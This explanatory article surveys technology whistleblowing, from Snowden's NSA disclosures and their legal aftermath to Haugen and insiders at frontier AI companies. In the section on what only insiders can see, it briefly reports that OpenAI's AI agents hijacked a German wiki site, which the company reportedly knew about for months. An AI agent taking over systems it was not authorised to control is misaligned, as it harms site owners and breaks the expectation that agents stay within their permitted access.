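# Technology whistleblowers from Snowden to Haugen, and what their cases mean for insiders at AI companies

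## What counts as whistleblowing, and where can a disclosure go?

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses information about wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act on it. The technology industry's two best-known examples are Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA) who gave classified documents to journalists in 2013, and Frances Haugen, who took internal Facebook research to the press and the authorities in 2021. Since 2024, employees of frontier-AI companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have also begun to speak out. Many of the dangers they describe involve no violation of existing law, which makes it harder to say who counts as a whistleblower and who should receive their disclosures.

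### Who counts as a whistleblower

Scholars define whistleblowing differently. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) sets out an influential six-part definition by Peter Jubb. A person with privileged access must intentionally release information about hidden wrongdoing in an organisation to an outside body that could remedy it, and the information must become public. Under this definition, an engineer who warns her own board is not a whistleblower, and neither is one whose tip to a regulator stays secret. The broader definition above includes both, and it fits real cases better because many insiders try several routes before anything becomes public.

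The words "serious danger" also matter because many existing whistleblower protections cover only violations of law, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a real risk without breaking any law.

Many leaks are not whistleblowing, such as when an employee sells a product plan to a competitor or an official leaks a proposed policy to see how voters react. Jubb contrasts the whistleblower with the informer, who trades an accusation for a personal benefit such as a shorter sentence. But motive alone is a poor test. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases, but also a grudge in at least a third and a financial motive in 27%. It is more useful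 to ask what the information concerns and who receives it.

The label also doesn't settle whether the person acted rightly. US officials called Snowden's conduct treasonous, while others called it heroic. Delmas counts disclosures like his as whistleblowing even though they are illegal, and treats their justification as a separate question. For a disclosure to be justified, she requires that the state is hiding serious wrongdoing or policies the public ought to debate, and that the insider tried lawful routes first (unless they were useless) and took serious precautions against harm.

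Public resignation overlaps with whistleblowing. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers who worked on safety guardrails at leading AI companies publicly quit in February 2026. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left that autumn with an essay in *The Atlantic*. Someone who quits and explains why has made an argument, perhaps at great personal sacrifice. The explanation becomes whistleblowing when it contains information the audience lacked.

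Jacob Coxon is a borderline case. When he left Anthropic in September 2026, he posted on X accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of putting the race with competitors ahead of safety, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. Much of that was an insider's judgement rather than a new fact, but a month later the Jamaica Observer called him a whistleblower in the headline of *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

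Collective employee protest, by contrast, aims to change the employer's own decision, and it can succeed without any outsider learning of it. In practice, protest and disclosure overlap. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) recounts one such protest from internal Slack messages, so somebody presumably also passed those messages to an outsider. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes similar pressure from researchers at several companies.

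The term "whistleblower" was openly disputed around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who said he knew of no law that protects a disclosure of that kind. Both statements can be true, because the word has an everyday moral sense as well as a narrower legal one, and a person can be a whistleblower in the moral sense without having legal protection.

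### Five channels

A disclosure channel is the route by which information leaves the insider's hands. Insiders often use more than one. In Beri and Baker's sample half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, yet at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. (The sample is small and skewed. The authors drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so quiet successes and quiet failures are both missing.)

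An **internal disclosure** goes to a manager, a compliance office or the board. They can act faster than anyone else, because they can delay a launch or order a fix the same day. Microsoft, for example, says employees can raise concerns about its AI safety framework through its existing channels, anonymously if they choose, and promises to protect them from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 75% for "speak-up culture" and quotes this written commitment, which doesn't show how the channel works in practice. An insider who reports internally loses the element of surprise, because a company unwilling to act then knows what the employee knows, and often who the employee is.

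An insider can disclose to a **regulator**, a public authority such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a state attorney general or, under the European Union's AI Act, a market surveillance authority. Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties. California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in the same week as the three dismissals. The insider loses control over timing and may hear nothing for years, and the regulator can act only within its legal remit. Regulators also have limited capacity. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate of 30 to 50 staff to sift them.

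**Legislature.** Members of a legislature can hold hearings, put questions on the public record and write new laws. US congressional committees can also compel evidence. Legislators cannot fine a company or withdraw a product, and a single member has much less power than a committee. After the OpenAI dismissals, Casar could only promise to send the company a demand for transparency. Coxon testified to New York City Council, which has even less power over an AI developer. A private briefing to legislative staff can keep an insider's name out of the news, but public testimony reveals it and exposes the witness to hostile questions and party politics.

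**Press.** Journalists can check a claim against other sources, put it to the company and publish it where regulators and legislators will see it, but they cannot compel anybody to answer. In a press partnership, the source gives material to chosen journalists and leaves them most of the editorial decisions, including what to publish and when. Delmas notes that press freedom protected the journalists who published Snowden's documents but not Snowden himself. Bullock reads California law as protecting employees who report to government or within the company, but not those who go to reporters.

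**Direct to the public.** An insider can publish a post, essay or book without anyone's permission. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and within a day or so Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed his concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Readers can apply pressure but can do little else. The insider also has no editor to check the work, no newspaper's lawyers and usually no anonymity.

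An outside safety organisation, the alleged recipient in the OpenAI case, doesn't fit neatly into any of the five. Its staff may understand a technical claim better than any regulator, but they have no power to investigate, and their legal status as recipients is unsettled.

### Anonymity, confidentiality and proof

An anonymous source hides their identity even from the recipient, while a confidential source shares it with the recipient, who promises not to reveal it. Newspapers blur the distinction by writing "anonymous sources" for people whose identities their reporters know. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources, most or all of whom were probably confidential.

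Beri and Baker's cases include one confidential source and one anonymous source. Thomas Tamm, a US Justice Department lawyer, was known to the *New York Times* reporters who kept his name secret. The source of the Panama Papers, a vast leak of offshore financial records, concealed his or her own identity. Anonymity protects a source better, since recipients cannot betray or surrender a name they do not have. It also makes the source harder to believe, because nobody can confirm that the person held a job that gave access to the information. Confidentiality lets the recipient check this, but the source must then depend on the recipient's discretion, security and willingness to resist a court. Neither protection is dependable, and of the four people in the sample who sought to stay unnamed, two (Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner) later had their identities exposed.

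Insiders face a related trade-off between offering documents and offering testimony as proof. The recipient can test documents without having to trust the insider, and the company will struggle to deny what its own files contain. But documents can mislead if the selection is partial or the context is missing. Copying files also leaves traces, and it may breach a contract or, with classified material, the criminal law. Testimony carries less of that risk and can convey things nobody wrote down, but its weight depends on the witness's reputation, which the company can attack, and on whether colleagues will say the same.

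### Contracts, shares and retaliation

Three arrangements affect an AI employee's decision to speak out. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism is based on public facts. Vested equity is company shares that an employee has already earned, though employees of private companies often cannot sell them freely.

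OpenAI combined all three. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox in May 2024, had seen the company's exit agreement, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced her description of it. The agreement barred departing staff from ever criticising OpenAI and from admitting that the NDA existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. Such a threat works without being carried out, because a former employee who cannot yet sell the shares stays exposed for years. Within about a week of the story, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual.

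Ordinary NDAs remained in place after that episode. William Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are details that would let a competitor copy a system. Confidential information is any non-public fact about the company, including internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. An insider who warns about a failed safety test could therefore breach an NDA without revealing a trade secret.

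Few people in the industry have openly taken that chance. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Christopher Wylie, who exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, as one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking his NDAs. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were asking for freedom to discuss AI risks publicly despite their NDAs, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* and Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

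Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, legal action or loss of pay imposed on someone for making a disclosure. Beri and Baker, using a wider definition that includes harassment, found it in 57% to 67% of their cases, a range that reflects gaps in the record. It is hard to establish that the disclosure was the reason for the punishment. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed told NPR that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI replies in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that they mishandled sensitive information. Any insider who discloses confidential material gives the employer a similar alternative explanation, and an outsider can rarely tell which one drove the decision.

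### What only insiders can see

Outsiders can examine a defective car or a polluted river, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside a handful of companies: unreleased models, results of dangerous-capability tests, and failures during training or internal use. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter signed by 13 current and former employees, argued that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about measures against them. California has since passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026.

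Outsiders do catch some incidents. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site, and independent researchers revealed it after the company had reportedly known for months. The researchers could find it because the damage was on the open internet. If the same behaviour had stayed inside a company's test environment, only its staff and invited evaluators could have found it. The same applies to the concerns Wright describes, about internal systems that some employees think are too powerful ever to release.

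Insiders can be wrong, and an engineer may know one team's test results without knowing how managers responded to them. This is a reason to take disclosures to recipients who can check them.

### Timeline, June 2013 to December 2026

The dates show when each case became public, up to early December 2026.

| Date | Person or group | Organisation | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Edward Snowden | NSA | Press |
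| March 2018 | Christopher Wylie | Cambridge Analytica | Press |
| September 2018 | Jack Poulson | Google | Resignation, press |
| September 2020 | Sophie Zhang | Facebook | Internal, then press |
| September–October 2021 | Frances Haugen | Facebook | Press, regulator, legislature |
| August 2022 | Peiter Zatko | Twitter | Regulator, legislature |
| May 2024 | Former employees, over exit agreements | OpenAI | Press |
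| June 2024 | Signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Direct to the public |
| March–April 2025 | Sarah Wynn-Williams | Meta (formerly Facebook) | Book, legislature |
| February 2026 | Departing safety researchers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Resignation |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Resignation, direct to the public |
| October 2026 | Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | Outside safety organisation (alleged) |
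| October 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI | Resignation, essay |
| November 2026 | Researchers seeking release from NDAs | Google DeepMind | Employee protest |
| November 2026 | Unnamed sources on unreleased models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Press |

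## What did Edward Snowden reveal, and what changed afterwards?

Edward Snowden copied the classified documents he gave to journalists while working in Hawaii for two NSA contractors, first Dell and then, from spring 2013, Booz Allen Hamilton. The *Guardian* published the first article on 5 June 2013, and several newspapers kept publishing stories based on the documents for years. Most of the activity they described had been officially approved. A secret court had approved the American phone-records program, and British ministers had signed the warrants for GCHQ, the UK's signals-intelligence agency. The public did not know how far these approvals had stretched the published laws. Programs that the published law turned out not to support eventually ended, but those it did support, or that legislators rewrote the law to allow, mostly survived.

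### How the programs worked

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which hears government applications in closed session, used this power to order certain phone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

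The NSA kept the records for five years. The *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, describes how analysts searched them. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism. An analyst could then pull up every number in contact with that "seed" (the first hop), all the contacts of those numbers (the second hop) and all of their contacts (the third). If each number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, the third hop alone would bring in 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

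Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, also covers the content of communications. It lets the government target foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify categories of intelligence once a year. The FISA court reviews the certifications and the rules for handling data, but not the list of targets.

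The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes two forms of collection under Section 702. In PRISM, the government sends a "selector", such as an email address, to an American internet company, which must hand over messages to and from that selector. Early news stories suggested that the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers, which the companies denied. In upstream collection, the companies that run the internet's main cables must help the NSA collect traffic in transit. In 2014 upstream collection also took in messages that only mentioned a selector, a practice the NSA stopped in 2017. It could also take in unrelated messages that travelled in the same bundle as a matching one.

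Section 702 bars the government from targeting Americans, but the government still collects their messages when they write to a target. Agencies can then search the stored data for a particular American. Most later disputes over the law have concerned those searches.

GCHQ's Tempora programme copied traffic first and selected from it later. The *Guardian* reported in June 2013 that the agency tapped fibre-optic cables where they came ashore in Britain, stored the content of the traffic for three days and the metadata (who contacted whom, and when) for 30, and let British and American analysts search both.

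The NSA also tried to defeat the encryption that protects banking, email and other internet traffic, in an effort codenamed Bullrun. Budget documents show about $250 million a year going to a project that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards institute NIST had approved in 2006. Encryption keys depend on random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. The generator held a secret number *s* and used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. It derived its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. A designer who chose the points so that *P = dQ*, and kept *d*, could work back from the output to *sQ* (after guessing a few missing bits), multiply by *d* to get *sP*, and so predict everything the generator would produce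 next.

Two Microsoft cryptographers had pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm it, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency held *d*.

### What officials had told Congress

On 12 March 2013, less than three months before the first article, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly", as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* recounts. By then the FISA court had been renewing the phone-records order for almost seven years. The order that the *Guardian* published required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call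 records every day, including those for purely local calls.

Clapper apologised in a letter dated 21 June, which his office released on 2 July, according to Roll Call's *Clapper Apologizes for ‘Erroneous’ Testimony to Congress* (2013). CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data* quotes him calling the answer "clearly erroneous". His explanations are hard to reconcile. In June he told NBC that he had given the least untruthful answer he could in public, but in the letter he said he had misunderstood and had been thinking of the content of communications, not phone records.

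The senators' conduct matters as much as Clapper's. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the committee let his false answer stand. Its members had access to classified briefings, and Wyden knew the true answer when he asked, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting the record in public. Legislative oversight existed, but the senators responsible for it could not tell voters that a senior official had misinformed them.

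### Insiders who had tried before

Critics of Snowden argue that he should have used official channels. Several NSA insiders had done so a decade earlier. William Binney, a mathematician and technical director at the agency, had helped design ThinThread, a data-sifting system with built-in privacy protections. Management preferred a much more expensive project, Trailblazer. Binney retired in October 2001. A year later, he joined two former colleagues and Diane Roark, a former House intelligence committee staffer, in asking the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Trailblazer for waste. Thomas Drake, who was still a senior executive at the NSA, gave the investigators evidence.

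The inspector general's classified report of 2004 supported much of their criticism, and the NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. But in 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of all five while investigating who had told the *New York Times* about warrantless wiretapping. None of them had, but Drake had spoken to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about waste at the agency. He says he passed on nothing classified. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten offences, five under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer, and served no time in prison. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped expose Drake to the prosecutors.

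Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to the press. Drake's case is relevant to Delmas's condition that an insider try lawful routes first unless they are useless, but it is an imperfect test because the formal complaint was about wasted money, and the inspector general largely agreed on that point. Drake also raised the legality of domestic surveillance with NSA lawyers and congressional investigators, with no visible result.

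Mark Klein took his concerns about surveillance to the courts and the press. As an AT&T technician in San Francisco, he learned that splitters were copying internet traffic from the company's cables and sending it to a locked room that only staff with NSA clearance could enter. In January 2006, after retiring, he took company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, which used them in a lawsuit against AT&T. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which gave telecom companies retroactive immunity if the attorney general certified that they had acted at the government's request, and the courts dismissed the lawsuit.

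The same Act created Section 702, the last step in a process that began when the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. The government first asked the FISA court to approve the collection, and then obtained a statute for it. Klein had good documents, a receptive judge and national coverage, but Congress responded by protecting the companies and giving the surveillance a legal basis.

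The bulk collection of phone records had also been reported before, by *USA Today* in May 2006. But the newspaper had no court order to publish as evidence, two of the phone companies denied taking part, and it withdrew part of the story. Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 mainly added proof that the collection was happening.

### Did Snowden raise his concerns internally?

Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials and that none had acted. He has also said that, as a contractor, he lacked the protection from retaliation that government employees had. (Congress extended some protection to intelligence contractors in 2018.)

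The NSA searched its files and in May 2014 released one email, from April 2013, in which Snowden asked the agency's lawyers about a training course. He wanted to know whether an executive order could override a statute. A lawyer replied that it could not and invited him to call. The email contains no complaint about surveillance, and Snowden was already in contact with reporters when he sent it. Documents that *Vice News* obtained in 2016 showed that Snowden had more contact with NSA staff over this question than the agency had first disclosed, but they contained no formal complaint about bulk collection. The House intelligence committee concluded that he had never taken such concerns to an oversight official.

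Conversations with colleagues may leave no record, so neither side can fully prove its case, though the written evidence favours the government. A formal complaint would probably have achieved little, because the NSA's leaders, the FISA court and the intelligence committees already knew about the phone-records program. Snowden was also objecting to the rules themselves rather than to a breach that an inspector general could act on.

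### How bulk collection of phone records ended

In August 2013 President Obama appointed a five-member review group that included a former deputy director of the CIA. In December it reported that the phone-records program had not been essential to preventing attacks, and recommended that the government stop holding the records itself. It also urged the government not to undermine encryption standards. In January 2014 Obama limited analysts to following two links of contact from a starting phone number, down from three, and required a FISA court judge to approve each starting number, but he let the collection continue for the time being.

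The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board went further a few days later. It found that Section 215 did not authorise the program, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Records of practically everyone's calls could count as "relevant" only if the word lost its meaning.
- The orders required companies to supply new records every day, where the statute concerned records they already had.
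- The statute allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them.

The board could not identify any threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), from the privacy group EPIC, reports that the members unanimously found the program had not proven useful in finding unknown terrorists or plots, while only a majority held that it exceeded the statute. These findings are more credible because the board had classified briefings and let the intelligence agencies check its facts. The board also found no evidence of bad faith by officials.

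Snowden's leaks largely prompted this inquiry, which thirteen senators requested a week after the first article. The FISA court also did not publish an opinion explaining why it thought the program lawful until August 2013, after the leaks and more than seven years after first approving it. Snowden's influence on the board's second report is less clear, because the board had made Section 702 a priority by March 2013, before the first article appeared.

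The documents also removed an obstacle to challenging surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could meet that requirement for its phone records because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the leaked order. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, in May 2015, a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The judges left the constitutional question open and did not halt the program, because the section was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating its replacement.

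Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, a day after Section 215 lapsed. The Act left call records with the phone companies, and the NSA needed a court order based on a specific search term to obtain them, up to two hops out (contacts and their contacts). Bulk collection ended that November. The Act also created a panel of outside lawyers to argue before the FISA court in significant cases, and required the government to review the court's important opinions for release.

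In 2018 the NSA deleted hundreds of millions of records from the system that had replaced its bulk collection of phone records, after finding that companies had sent it data it had no right to receive. It shut the system down in early 2019. The privacy board later found that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and had produced unique information only twice. Section 215's expanded powers expired in March 2020, and Congress has not restored them.

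The appeals court decided *United States v. Moalin* that September. It was the one case the board had considered an arguable success for the program. A jury had convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, in February 2013 of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He learned that phone records had played a part only because an FBI official cited his case while defending the program to Congress after the leaks. The court held that the collection had broken the law and might well have been unconstitutional, but it upheld the conviction because the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence. The judges added that the classified record contradicted any suggestion by officials that the program was important to the investigation.

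### European courts and company encryption

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data-protection regulator in June 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the PRISM documents showed the NSA could obtain it. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the transfers lacked adequate protection and struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement thousands of companies used to make them. In 2020 the court struck down Safe Harbour's successor, Privacy Shield. This time it examined Section 702 directly and found that American law neither limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary nor gave Europeans an effective remedy.

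These rulings threatened transatlantic business, which gave the US government a reason to act. A 2022 executive order limited surveillance of foreigners and created a body to hear their complaints. The European Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

In *Big Brother Watch v. UK*, campaigners and journalists used the Tempora documents to challenge GCHQ's bulk interception. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2021 that the British system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The court found that a government minister had authorised the warrants without an independent check, that warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and that GCHQ could search for a named individual without prior internal approval. But it held that bulk interception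 can be lawful if a state has adequate safeguards at each stage.

Technology companies responded faster than any court. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data as it passed between data centres within Google's and Yahoo's networks. The data was often unencrypted, and the companies had not agreed to the copying. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft encrypted their internal links or sped up work already under way. In 2014 Apple made its phones much harder for Apple itself to unlock, and in 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which hides messages even from the service that carries them.

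Some of this would have happened anyway. Gmail had encrypted users' connections by default since 2010. But Clapper, who had no reason to praise Snowden, said in 2016 that the disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Encryption protects people whatever their nationality and doesn't need Congress to renew it. However, it does little against PRISM when a company holds messages in readable form and is ordered to hand them over.

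### What survived

Britain kept most of its disputed surveillance powers and wrote them into law, so residents now know far more about what their government may do. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 gave an explicit legal basis to bulk interception, bulk hacking and the bulk collection of communications data. It also allowed the government to make internet providers keep records, for up to a year, of the services their customers connect to. As a safeguard, a judicial commissioner must now approve a minister's warrant before it takes effect.

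Section 702 survived for similar reasons. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in July 2014 that the statute clearly authorised PRISM and that the core of the program was lawful. It thought the program came close to the constitutional line because the government collected an unknown, potentially large volume of Americans' communications and ran searches for them. The board also judged the program valuable, whereas defenders of the phone-records program never had a comparable finding to cite. PBS quotes the board's finding that Section 702 had played a "key role in discovering and disrupting specific terrorist plots".

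Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018 and, after a short extension, for two more in April 2024. The 2024 law added restrictions on FBI searches but widened the range of companies that could receive orders. An amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

### The lapse of 2026

The warrant dispute returned as the 2024 renewal neared its expiry in April 2026. That month, the House rejected a five-year and an 18-month renewal because of Republican defections (Michigan Public, 2026). After a ten-day extension, the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but Peller and Pecorin (2026) expected it to struggle in the Senate. Congress instead passed a further 45-day extension, which the president signed on 30 April.

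By early June, a compromise to renew Section 702 with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement seemed within reach. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice, because they feared he would misuse the data, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). A Senate vote on an extension failed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass a stopgap on 11 June, and Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June.

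The surveillance continued. Under transition rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing court orders and the directives to companies under them remain valid until they expire. The FISA court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can run until March 2027. The Brennan Center, a legal-policy institute that favours reform, cites a 2008 case in which Yahoo refused to obey a directive after an earlier law had lapsed, and the court ruled that the directive was still binding. Without a new law, the government will generally have to seek an individual order for each target from March 2027, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

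Both parties' intelligence specialists want to avoid that. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to act before January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. After that, he warned, "it's going to be a very different 702". In *EFF to Congress*, Guariglia (2026) objects to settling the question in a must-pass bill. Wyden, who had questioned Clapper 13 years earlier, opposes a quick renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The law was still expired on 20 November.

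Snowden contributed indirectly to the lapse. His documents started a public debate about a little-known program and led to the USA FREEDOM Act, which pushed the government to release FISA court opinions. One opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of Section 702 data and other holdings, which strengthened the demand for a warrant requirement. But Congress had renewed the law twice since 2013, and it might well have done so again without the Pulte appointment.

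### The charges and exile

In June 2013 federal prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act of 1917: unauthorised communication of national defence information and wilful communication of classified communications intelligence. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison.

The Act has no public-interest defence. A jury would have to decide whether Snowden knowingly gave protected information to people not entitled to it. It could not acquit him on the legal ground that a program was unlawful or that the public gained from knowing about it. Judges in other leak cases have also kept evidence of good motives from jurors, though such arguments could still affect the sentence. Snowden has said that he would return if he could explain his reasons to a jury. His opponents reply that someone who breaks the law on principle should accept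 the consequences, and that a general public-interest defence would let any employee with a security clearance decide what to declassify.

Snowden was in Hong Kong when the first articles appeared. He flew to Moscow on 23 June 2013, apparently on his way to Latin America, but the United States had revoked his passport, and he spent more than a month in the airport before Russia granted him temporary asylum. President Putin made him a citizen in 2022. Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026) places him in Moscow and reports his lawyer's statement that his wife and children are now applying for citizenship too. The US government sued him over his 2019 memoir because he had not submitted it for review before publication, and won a judgment of more than $5 million.

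### How much damage did he do?

The House intelligence committee made the fullest public case against Snowden. In September 2016, after a two-year review, its members from both parties unanimously endorsed a report that called him a disgruntled employee, not a whistleblower. They found that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programs of great interest to America's adversaries rather than individual privacy. They said the losses had caused tremendous damage to national security and that he had been in contact with Russian intelligence since reaching Moscow. They also noted that he began mass downloading in the summer of 2012, about eight months before the Clapper testimony that he has called a breaking point.

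Snowden disputes the official totals and denies cooperating with Russia. He says he gave all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and took none to Moscow. Barton Gellman, one of those journalists, found errors in the committee's account of Snowden's life. For example, the committee wrote that he left army training because of shin splints, but he had broken bones in his legs. It also wrote that he never earned a high-school equivalency certificate, but Maryland's records showed that he had. These errors are minor compared with the alleged harm, but the facts were easy to check. The committee also chose not to interview Snowden or other likely trial witnesses, to avoid interfering with a prosecution.

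Other evidence is mixed. Michael Rogers, who took over the NSA in 2014, said that some terrorist groups had changed how they communicated because of the leaks, but he did not call the damage catastrophic. A study that year by the security firm Flashpoint found no significant change in the encryption methods that jihadists used online. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when the Justice Department charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate, but that he had also harmed American interests and should face trial.

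The strongest evidence of damage remains classified, so outsiders cannot weigh it. The committee's objection to how much Snowden copied is harder to answer than its claims about his character. The phone-records order alone was enough to start the process that ended bulk collection, and that process did not require him to copy files about foreign military programs.

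## What did Frances Haugen reveal about Facebook, and what changed afterwards?

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on misinformation. She left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal research, presentations and staff discussions. None of it was classified, and most of it described business decisions that broke no obvious law. She mainly accused executives of reassuring the public, legislators and investors about risks that the company's own researchers had documented. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, replied that she had misread the research and had never worked on many of the subjects it covered.

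Within two weeks of the first news story, Facebook suspended plans for a children's version of Instagram. Within ten weeks, a group of US states had opened an investigation that led in 2026 to a settlement worth up to $17 billion. Haugen had less influence on the British and European laws often listed among her achievements, because both governments had published drafts before anyone outside the company saw the documents.

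### Exemptions, ranking and languages

The *Wall Street Journal* published its first story from the documents on 13 September 2021. It described XCheck, or "cross-check", a program Facebook had set up to avoid embarrassing mistakes with prominent accounts. Moderators or software could immediately remove an ordinary user's post if it appeared to break the rules, but posts by users on the XCheck list went to a separate queue for better-trained staff and usually stayed up in the meantime. Some accounts were exempt from penalties. By 2020 the list had grown to at least 5.8 million people, far more than the reviewers could handle. In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down.

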